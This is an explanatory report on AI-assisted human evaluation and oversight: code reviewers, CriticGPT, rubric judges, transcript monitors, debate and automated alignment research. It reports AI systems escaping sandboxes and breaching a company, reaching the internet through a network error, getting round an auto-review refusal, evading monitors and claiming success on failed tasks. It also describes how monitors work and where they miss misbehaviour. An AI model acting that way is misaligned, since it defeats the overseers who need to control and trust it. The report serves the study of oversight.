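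These figures are good evidence that many engineers find the comments useful. They are much weaker evidence of how many bugs the reviewer misses, because engineers can react only to comments it posted. Trębacz and colleagues also do not state what share of comments receive a reaction, and people who react may differ from those who don't.

A reaction also reflects what a developer believes about a comment, and the belief may be wrong. Trębacz described several occasions when she thought a comment on her own old code was mistaken, then discovered after an hour of close work that the reviewer was right. The experienced software engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to tell which were correct in code they did not maintain. An engineer who reacts after a minute could just as easily approve a mistaken comment.

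Over-reliance could make the reactions look better, since people who trust the reviewer more will question it less. Trębacz said that OpenAI had started to see people depend on the reviewer for verification, and that they might assume code was safe to deploy once the reviewer had approved it. Her team watches for problems that remain after review, and according to the written report, merged changes now need fewer bug fixes later. The report gives no figures, and a count of fixes would miss bugs that nobody has noticed.

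The reviewer and the programmer are also the same model given different tasks. They could therefore share blind spots, and the model might learn to write code whose flaws its own review misses. OpenAI looks for this by comparing the reviewer's work on code from people and from Codex. Of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, 53% led to a change. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer makes poorer comments on code from its own model, or that people take less trouble over code they did not write.

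A second comparison used bugs that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. When the researchers reduced its computation, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code. This fits the worry about shared blind spots, although the two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty. The bugs came from comments by an earlier review model, so the test left out any that both people and that model had missed.

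#### A different judge for training

OpenAI says that when it trains models to write code, automated checks score the results. The reviewer would be close to the arrangement that Leike and colleagues proposed if the code author's decisions trained the next Codex model instead. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the training checks should differ from the reviewer that engineers see. These checks are meant to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to infer what the programmer intended.

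Trębacz and colleagues fear that using one judge both to review engineers' code and to supply the training reward would make it worse at each job. A model trained heavily to score well with that judge might write overcautious or oddly stylised code that people dislike. Using separate judges avoids some of these problems, but then success with engineers is no evidence that the training reward is sound.

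Trębacz said in her talk that deployment gives OpenAI an opportunity to obtain "extra training signals for recursive reward modeling". For example, OpenAI could reward the AI reviewer for comments that led to useful changes, then use the improved reviewer to help people judge code for training the next AI programmer. Neither the talk nor the report describes a model that OpenAI trained in this way.

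### Written rules and model judges

Automated checks for code are part of a wider change in who does the judging. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, set the pattern for judgements that cannot be made by running a test. People write a set of principles, the "constitution", and a model applies them. The model first criticises its own answers using a principle and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. The AI feedback described earlier comes next, with the principles guiding the model's choice between two answers.

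The self-criticism resembles the critiques that CriticGPT gave raters, except that no person reads each critique before it affects training. People still decide what the principles say, so on harmlessness they influence training through the rules for judging answers rather than through judgments of individual answers.

A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy usually means collecting new labels and retraining. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* (2025) describes an alternative that OpenAI released in October 2025. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, which saves a great deal of labour. OpenAI built the released models on an internal tool called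 Safety Reasoner, which it had trained to label content consistently under a given policy. The method needs more computation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on complex risks.

Model judges also score safety tests. OpenAI reports in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that "LLM-based grading models" checked whether the model's answers were unsafe under the company's policies. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) call model judges the default alternative to human evaluation when there is too much output for people to assess.

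#### How a rubric moves the blind spot

Many of these judges use a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. For example, a rubric for the file-opening function from the previous section might give 2 points for opening files inside `/safedir`, 3 for blocking attempts to leave the folder with `../`, and 3 for refusing files in neighbouring folders with similar names. ChatGPT's flawed function would score 5 out of 8, which is a better assessment than that of a tired rater who tested two files and would probably have approved it.

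If the person writing the rubric had not thought of neighbouring folders, the same function would score 5 out of 5. The rubric also does not mention symbolic links, so a program that used `commonpath` without following links would score 8 out of 8 despite its remaining security flaw. A careful expert can put more thought into a rubric than a rater can into each answer, but anything the expert forgets is missing from every judgement. Leike and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked people to divide an evaluation into parts.

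Rubrics can also favour answers for reasons their writers did not intend. HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, scores answers against written criteria. OpenAI points out in Astra's system card that longer answers have more chances to meet these criteria, so it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. If a developer used the uncorrected score as a training reward, it would reward the model for writing longer answers.

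Other faults are harder to correct with a formula. Quinn and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that identifies the customer, explains its plan and ends with a polished confirmation, although the booking has failed. A judge that reads the conversation may give the agent credit for the confirmation. In their experiment with a simulated customer-service task, a small model judging with a general rubric passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. A rubric developed from attempts with known outcomes reduced this to 11.5%, a difference of only three attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model judge can mistake fluency for success than that the new rubric solves the problem. Its judge was also far smaller than those used by the leading developers.

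Public evidence is less specific about how far AI-assisted human judgements now train frontier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* covers changes that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The company was improving reward models, whose scores shape training, so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of training. It was also trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in "rewards, graders, tools or oversight". The article does not describe where the reward models learned their standards. People may have supplied some of the examples, with or without AI help.

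Anthropic also probably still uses human judgements in training alongside AI feedback, though the evidence is second-hand. OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a vendor's blog post, describes Anthropic's documents for Claude 4 and its 2026 constitution as combining Constitutional AI with human feedback and choices by crowd workers. This account doesn't establish whether the crowd workers had help from a model.

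### Models that read transcripts before people do

People have kept a more direct role in monitoring, where OpenAI uses models to search for misbehaviour and alert its staff. A coding agent can work for hours and produce a transcript too long for anyone to read in full, and a failure may be visible only in the sequence of its actions.

OpenAI expanded this monitoring after failures in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model for long-running tasks had behaved in ways that tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning everything a model does on a task. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use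 of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it had considered riskiest. It then extended the monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Help Net Security reported that monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered every internal deployment that used tools.

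Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the layers of checks. Activation probes, which detect patterns inside a model, look for early signs of trouble. Reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. Staff receive the alert and can investigate, and OpenAI states in Astra's system card that they can stop the work.

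OpenAI tested this system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later. In September, a model in training exploited an error in the network settings to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

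The September case is more convincing because OpenAI designed the new safeguards after studying the Hugging Face attack. But both results cover only incidents that OpenAI knows about. As with the code reviewer, people mostly see what a model selects for them, so a dangerous transcript that no monitor flags may never reach anyone who could recognise it.

#### A safety assessment made mostly by models

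In one assessment for Astra's release, models took over many of the steps. OpenAI wanted to estimate how Astra would behave as a coding agent for OpenAI employees, so it had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 past tasks from the same points. A language model simulated the tools they tried to use. Another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell the simulated work from the original, and mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor then rated each result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

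The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one example, Astra changed a safeguard against deploying unreviewed code because the user had asked it to deploy from an unreviewed branch.

The assessment covered more than 100,000 such results, which would be impractical for people to judge with equal care. But its accuracy depends on the monitor, which looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less information that could incriminate it than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to. Astra may therefore have been flagged less often partly because its misbehaviour is harder to see. OpenAI treats the result as one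 signal among several, and Astra also did better in tests that looked at its actions.

The monitor's verdicts are not meant to be used to reward the model for reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI writes that it is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its chain of thought. If a developer penalized a model for incriminating thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before. Developers therefore have a reason to keep this kind of monitoring out of training, whereas recursive reward modelling depends on using assisted judgements in training.

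OpenAI's tools make some decisions without human involvement. Auto-review, a feature of Codex, has a second model assess certain commands before an agent can run them outside its sandbox. If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In a test that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

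### Debate, recursion and what developers disclose

In 2022, OpenAI listed debate among the techniques it wanted to use to supervise harder tasks. Neither the report on its code reviewer nor the chapter on data and training in Astra's system card describes training by debate, or by more than one recursive step. But the report is about a product, the system card is mainly about safety tests, and developers do not publish everything they do in training. Another company may also have tried either method without reporting it.

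OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to make the model more resistant to malicious instructions while preserving its ability to do legitimate work. A successful attack exposes a weakness, somewhat as a good debater exposes a false claim, but the attacker succeeds by making the model misbehave, not by persuading a judge who hears two sides and decides which answer is right. This training can make a model harder to manipulate without helping a person check an answer they do not understand.

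Reports from outside inspectors could confirm or correct some of OpenAI's claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get access to OpenAI's internal systems, which could include training data, source code and monitoring systems. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is to look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. None of the assignments ITPro lists is specifically about how human raters work, so what happened to the 2024 plan for CriticGPT may remain unknown.

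The table applies the six conditions from the previous section to the main systems. "None" in the fifth column usually means a model makes the decision.

| System | Date | Who decides | Do the judgements train a model? | Conditions met | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | A model on harmlessness, people on helpfulness | Yes | None for the model's judgements | Developer's research paper |
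| CriticGPT in ChatGPT labelling | June 2024 | Human rater | Planned, completion unconfirmed | 1 and 2 in experiments, 3 if completed | Announcement by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant | 2025 | A model when confident, otherwise a person | Not reported, the work was an experiment | 1 for the sentences that people rate | Research paper by Jain and colleagues |
| Safety graders for GPT-5 | August 2025 | Grading model | Not reported, used for tests | None | System card by OpenAI |
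| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | A model applies the policy, developers choose how to use its labels | Not reported | None | News report by Help Net Security |
| Codex code reviewer | Late 2025 | Author of the code | Described as an opportunity | 1, with 2 unclear | Report by Trębacz and colleagues, talk by Trębacz |
| Checks for training Codex | December 2025 | Automated checks | Yes | None | Report by Trębacz and colleagues |
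| Simulated deployment of Astra | September 2026 | Monitor model | Not reported, used to estimate risk | None | System card by OpenAI |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's frontier models | July to November 2026 | Models select cases, staff decide whether to intervene | Not reported | 1 for the cases that reach staff | Posts by OpenAI, news report by Business Today |

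## Four views of what the partial record shows

OpenAI's public accounts describe giving human judges a single AI helper, but they don't describe training by debate or a second recursive step. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Some see the start of a method that needs extending. Others think a single helper was never the part of the method that offered safety. A third group thinks today's tasks are too easy to teach us much, and a fourth expects models to take over the research before human raters have to judge anything much harder. Several of the people discussed below hold more than one of these views.

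### A first step that can be extended

Jan Leike has argued for extending assisted evaluation since 2018, when he led the paper on recursive reward modelling. He later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems far more capable than people, and then moved to Anthropic.

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, starts from the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He defends this with everyday examples. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. The example closest to the work he wants to supervise is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

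That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the committees would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't prove that either committee was right, since reviewers, like raters, can all miss the same flaws. But Leike's argument only requires that a review be informative and take a small fraction of the effort that the work took.

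He needs people with an AI assistant to have an advantage over a similarly capable model that produces the work. He doesn't need unaided people to recognise every piece of bad work, because if they could, plain RLHF would be enough.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan asked Leike how AI-assisted human evaluation leads to supervision of harder tasks. Leike described a critic as the next step up from RLHF and the simplest assistant used in recursive reward modelling.

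Leike writes that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely" and only has to scale far enough for people to use it to supervise a lot of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) prefers to describe the problem as supervising agents on hard tasks rather than supervising agents smarter than people. Difficulty comes in degrees, so on this description a method can be useful long before it is complete.

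McAleese and colleagues, who included Leike, reached a similar conclusion after building CriticGPT. They call critics "a promising start", and expect people to need them more over time because models will keep improving and human intelligence will not. Their argument depends on a stated assumption that raters who catch more bugs will produce data that trains a better model. They did not test this because they considered it too expensive to run RLHF with and without critics. The assumption might fail, they say, because a critic can remove some human biases while adding consistent ones of its own, and training amplifies consistent errors.

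Filan objected in the interview that because people also rate the critiques, developers may end up with a critic whose comments merely sound right. People who rely on it would then get better at spotting things that seem like problems, and every step of the series would look like progress.

Leike agreed that this was one of the key things to figure out, and thought researchers could measure it. They could deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether assisted people catch it. They could also compare what a model can detect with what it reports:

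1. Someone plants a subtle flaw in an answer.
2. Researchers train a copy of the model to tell flawed answers from the originals, and record how often it succeeds.
3. They ask the model to criticise the flawed answer, and record how often it mentions the flaw.

A large gap between the two results would mean the model can detect problems it does not mention. OpenAI's early measurements found a surprisingly small gap, although Leike worried that it did not shrink as models got larger. Filan pointed out that the comparison works only if the planted flaws really are flaws. Leike conceded that the comparison gives no perfect ground truth, but said that a person who knows why an answer is supposed to be worse can check that reason much more easily than they could find the flaw from scratch.

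His 2022 post also lists cases where evaluation is harder than production. Anyone can write their own signature, for example, but it is difficult to tell a real one from a forgery. Code from a hostile AI system could be another case, because people could not safely run it to see what happens and might find it easier to rewrite the program themselves than to find a hidden flaw.

### Only an opponent gives assurance

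Advocates of debate start from the hostile case. Suppose a critic catches 90 of every 100 bugs in a model's programs, and training then removes exactly the bugs it catches. The critic will catch none of the bugs that remain, even though its ability hasn't changed. We can therefore infer little from its earlier score about how it will perform on a model that has trained against it. Developers could retrain the critic, but somebody would first have to find the bugs it missed, and they built the critic because people were missing bugs.

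In debate, a second model has an incentive to look for those last ten bugs, because exposing one wins the game. If honesty is the winning strategy, as Irving and colleagues hope, neither debater needs to want to tell the truth, but the judge still has to care about it. That is reasonable to ask of a person, but a much bigger assumption if the judge is another model.

A proof about a debate game offers a different reason for trust than a good record in use, because it covers every case that meets its conditions, not just the cases people have met so far. Developers would therefore know what to check before relying on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the claims a developer would have to defend to show that a system trained through debate is safe.

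Google DeepMind's preference for debate also rests on theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope that it learns what the supervisor meant without copying the mistakes. The company's researchers are more hopeful about using debate to improve the supervisor's judgements than about controlling how a model generalises. They write that this preference is "currently due to our belief about debate's theoretical properties". They also want research on combining the strengths of people and AI, which is closer to the ordinary assistance that Jain and colleagues studied.

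Supporters of critic models do not reject debate. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a single critique may be substantially weaker than a longer exchange, and Leike told Filan that his team wanted to compare all the methods by experiment. He also wanted more theoretical work on scalable oversight. The two sides disagree mostly about what should come first. Leike expects to learn how far a method can be trusted by building it and measuring the results, while advocates of debate want a reason to expect honesty to win before relying on experiments.

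They also differ over obfuscated arguments, which are a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime. If the claim is false, the opponent may have to find a divisor to refute it, which could take too long for any computer. Leike replies that people can learn how a statistical test for primes works and accept its result as evidence. If a model relies on an intuition it cannot explain, an assistant can point out the missing evidence and people can reject the work, whether or not it is correct.

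This policy protects people from a hidden flaw but means throwing away good work. Leike thinks that loss is acceptable for an AI alignment researcher because, unlike a commercial product, it doesn't have to compete in a market. Other uses could be harder. He discusses a scenario in which a model can predict how a new drug will affect the body but cannot explain why. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and the trials might miss side effects that take years to appear.

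### Easy tasks and hard ones

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the hard part of oversight had not yet begun. He thinks supervising a system less capable than its supervisor should not be very difficult, because a person can read what the system did, decide whether something went wrong, fix it and check again. The hard part starts when the work is too complex, or its flaws too subtle, for a person to check reliably that way. He wrote that in late 2025 people sometimes needed a model's help with long transcripts, but only because there was so much to read.

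If Hubinger is right, the code reviewer and transcript monitors described in the previous section do not meet the last condition on the checklist, because they save time on work that people could have checked themselves. McAleese and colleagues seemed to disagree when they wrote in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate the output of large language models without help. The two claims can both be true, since a paid rater may miss a flaw that a specialist with plenty of time would find. A helper that brings the rater up to the specialist's level is useful, but its success is weak evidence about work that specialists cannot judge either.

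Hubinger also doubts that future misbehaviour will be as easy to spot. He describes training as selecting among the personas, or characters, that a model can imitate. A weak model is bad at imitating a scheming superintelligence, so training does not favour that persona. A more capable model might imitate it well and hide its intentions. The misaligned personas that researchers had found by late 2025 were easy to detect, partly because they wrote out their misaligned reasoning, so catching them is limited evidence that people could catch a more careful one.

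In early 2024 he worried most about the danger of training models to pursue goals over long periods in the real world, as the head of a company does. He gave it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Nearly two years later he still considered it the most concerning danger, and wrote that developers had done too little of this training to find out whether he was right.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, accepts that no model is reliably smarter than people yet, but argues that some are already "pretty smart and very aligned", so developers can use them to monitor the next generation. Like recursive reward modelling, this plan relies on the unproven assumption that a safe system is enough to keep a more capable successor safe.

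Doubts about that step apply more to some methods than to others, so someone could expect recursion to fail and still have hopes for the alternatives. Recursive reward modelling uses weaker supervision to build stronger supervision, and at some point the weaker supervision may not be enough. In debate, the two models can remain evenly matched however capable they become, though the judge does not improve with them. Other methods try to extract information from a model's internal workings. Hubinger himself wants more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on scalable oversight that can work without people supplying the right answers. He thinks a more capable model will be better at behaving well in a test, but not necessarily better at avoiding thinking about the test.

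Like Hubinger, Leike doesn't expect recursion to work forever. They disagree mainly about what developers can achieve before it reaches its limit.

### Handing the research to models

If recursion only has to last until models can do alignment research, developers may not need human raters to judge ever harder answers. OpenAI's plan in 2022 already combined RLHF and AI-assisted evaluation with automated alignment research. By January 2026, automation was at the centre of Leike's case. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues as follows:

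1. Aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but people do not have to do it directly.
2. They need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it well.
3. They can check this model's work, because it is at about their own level and in their own field.
4. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model can work it out too.

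In 2023, Leike told Filan that he expected the automated researcher to start by finding better ways to align its own successor, which would then take on harder problems. He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the work, because the part left to people limits the speed. If people still do 1% of the work, they can get through at most a hundred times as much.

By the end of 2025, according to Leike, models at Anthropic wrote almost all the research code, did most of the transcript reading and could run standard experiments with little help. In an informal poll that November, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Taken literally, this means the tools increased each remaining person's output by about 11–33%, which is valuable but far less than a hundredfold.

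Models also do much of the judging. In automated auditing, people give one model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and it tries to make the model under test misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls automated auditing Anthropic's best, though very imperfect, measure of alignment, and reports large improvements on it during 2025. People don't have to compare pairs of answers, so they can spend their time deciding what to test and how to respond to the results.

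The plan depends on people being able to recognise good research. Leike reports little progress on supervising hard tasks that lack clear answers, but thinks much of alignment research can avoid the problem by using numerical measures. One is the performance gap recovered, which applies when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{strong model's best score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

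Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a strong model could reach 80% with perfect supervision. A method that gets the model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap. An automated researcher can try thousands of methods and keep those that score highest on this measure. For work without such a measure, Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones.

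A reader commenting on Leike's post explains why replication might not be enough. Human science corrects its errors partly because separate groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and repeating the work with another copy will not expose it. The raters in the shop example shared a blind spot in the same way, but here it would affect a whole field. The reader adds that research judgement is hard to isolate and check, because even a routine coding task involves dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention.

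*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also focuses on whether people can tell if the research is good enough, and notes that some kinds of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Automation leaves people with fewer judgements, but each one matters more. A rater who approves a bad program adds one misleading example to the training data, while a researcher who approves a flawed training method could pass its flaws on to every later model. Leike wrote in 2022 that AI-written alignment research needs especially intense scrutiny, because a misaligned system could use the research to gain power.

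Hubinger calls handing alignment research over to models "a very good plan", but wants people to keep working on the hard problems too. This is because aligning the automated researcher may already require solving some of them, and people who have not studied a problem will struggle to judge a model's work on it. He also worries that a race between developers could leave the models too little time to finish the research. Leike agrees that alignment is "on easy mode" with today's models and that nobody has solved it for superintelligence. He is more confident than Hubinger that gradual improvements to current models will produce a researcher that people can trust.

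### Five questions on which they part

1. Does AI help improve people's judgement? Leike needs it to, both for extending critiques and for checking automated research. Hubinger could accept that it does so on today's tasks and remain just as worried.

2. Does an opponent add anything to a single helper? Advocates of debate think so. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but gives little benefit when they do not.

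3. Does better judgement improve training? McAleese and colleagues assume that it does. If they are wrong, help for raters could improve tests and audits while leaving the next model no better.

4. Does honesty win in principle? This matters most to advocates of debate, because it is their main reason for preferring an opponent to a critic. Leike could do without a proof as long as his measurements keep working.

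5. Does any of it survive repetition? Leike needs enough steps to reach a trustworthy automated researcher, and Hubinger doubts that success on work people can check tells us whether those steps will hold. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet evaluated recursive reward modelling on realistic tasks.

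## Whether AI help makes human raters more accurate

A person with an AI helper can be more accurate than a person alone but less accurate than the helper alone, so an experiment's result depends on which of these it compares. A rater who accepts every complaint from an AI critic will also report many flaws, including some that don't exist, so the number of flaws reported doesn't measure accuracy.

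### Two experiments from 2022

OpenAI's claim that a critic helped people find 50% more flaws comes from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked paid labellers to list all the flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Aided labellers also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt or edit.

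To find out whether the extra flaws were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot error. Unaided labellers found the planted error 27% of the time and aided labellers 45%. The people who had planted the errors judged 71% of the aided labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unaided labellers' critiques. The help therefore led labellers to report more real flaws and more false ones, in about the same proportion as before. It also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9.

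Saunders and colleagues first asked labellers to compare two answers, as raters do in RLHF, but found that task harder to work with. Their results therefore do not show whether people who find more flaws also choose better between two answers.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) scored people on whether they answered multiple-choice questions correctly while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read. The researchers used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts, so the participants' answers can be checked against a more reliable source.

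| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In this study, people working with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, but the figures come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task because both had beaten the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a more capable system could not count on.

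With help on the exam questions, people's average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims about subjects they didn't know. Some learned to ask the model for separate facts before asking for its answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. For the stories, one participant found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation and check it against the text.

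### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

With CriticGPT, this research moved from summaries and quizzes to programs written by ChatGPT. Saunders and colleagues had trained their model to imitate human critiques. McAleese and colleagues instead used RLHF, with contractors rating critiques of code in which the contractors had planted bugs. The contractors tested each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Each contractor also described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code, and rated this description alongside three critiques written by models.

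Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests than critics whose training included planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

Like OpenAI's later code reviewer, CriticGPT has to balance missed bugs against false alarms. Longer critiques tend to catch more bugs but also include more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. Its full critique of the `/safedir` function included the useful comment about similarly named folders and symbolic links, but also warned that opening files only for reading might create vulnerabilities. The task only required reading files, so a programmer who acted on this warning would have wasted their time.

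McAleese and colleagues adjusted the balance with a search procedure. It makes the model quote some part of the program and comment on it, in four different versions. The reward model picks the best two, and the procedure extends each of them in four new ways. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques (4 from the first round and 8 from each of the next three). The procedure keeps the one with the highest total of

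$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages quoted}$$

where $\lambda$ is a bonus for length. In an invented case, a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.3$ the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The four settings in the experiments gave critiques with an average of two to five comments, and most of the published results use the setting that gave four. A developer can therefore choose between missed bugs and false alarms without retraining the critic, although McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

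### What contractors gained from the critic

The human reviewers in these experiments came from the pool of contractors who worked on ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically took about 50 minutes to write a review, so they were not especially inexperienced or rushed.

CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs planted in programs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought unaided people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of a particular programming library, and some bugs were very hard to find.

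The difference was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. These bugs were easier to catch and less serious, partly because the researchers only knew about bugs that an earlier rater had caught.

#### Two results of 63%

The paper's abstract gives 63% as the share of cases in which contractors preferred a model's critique to a human one. OpenAI's announcement gives the same number for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, which the researchers had prompted to act as a critic. Both are right, because they refer to two different comparisons on the naturally occurring bugs that happened to come out almost the same:

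| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |

The last row is the source of OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Other contractors preferred an aided critique to an unaided critique of the same program about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The figure doesn't mean that aided people found 60% more bugs or were right 60% of the time. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially when they had no reference bug to go by.

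#### What people added to the critic

Contractors with AI help started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

Contractors with CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques included fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT could also have reduced its false alarms with a smaller length bonus, but it would then have missed more real problems. At the same rate of false alarms, contractors with CriticGPT missed fewer real problems than CriticGPT alone.

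The contractors were good at rejecting CriticGPT's mistaken comments, but they seldom pointed out problems it had missed. This is a weakness for supervision, because if a model learns to write bugs that the critic doesn't catch, a person who mostly edits the critic's list is unlikely to find them.

#### Mistakes in "flawless" answers

OpenAI also used CriticGPT to look for mistakes in ChatGPT's training data, most of it unrelated to code. The researchers generated critiques of many answers that a first rater had called flawless. When a critique reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of answers that a first had called flawless.

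The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding mistakes. Suppose CriticGPT reported a problem in 2,500 of 10,000 "flawless" answers. Contractors would then downgrade 600, or 6% of the whole set, the same number that second readers would downgrade without critiques. If CriticGPT reported problems in 5,000, contractors would downgrade 1,200, or twice as many.

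Even in the first case the critic would be useful, since contractors would have to read only a quarter of the answers. But to measure its effect on accuracy, researchers would have to show the same suspicious answers to some people with critiques and to others without, then have experts decide who was right. Otherwise, some of the 24% could be contractors persuaded by a mistaken critique.

#### Choosing the correct program

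McAleese and colleagues did run one experiment in which they could check whether people chose the correct answer from a pair. They took a set of hard programming problems and, for each one, found a ChatGPT solution that passed the tests and another that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, without running the code. The critiques made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

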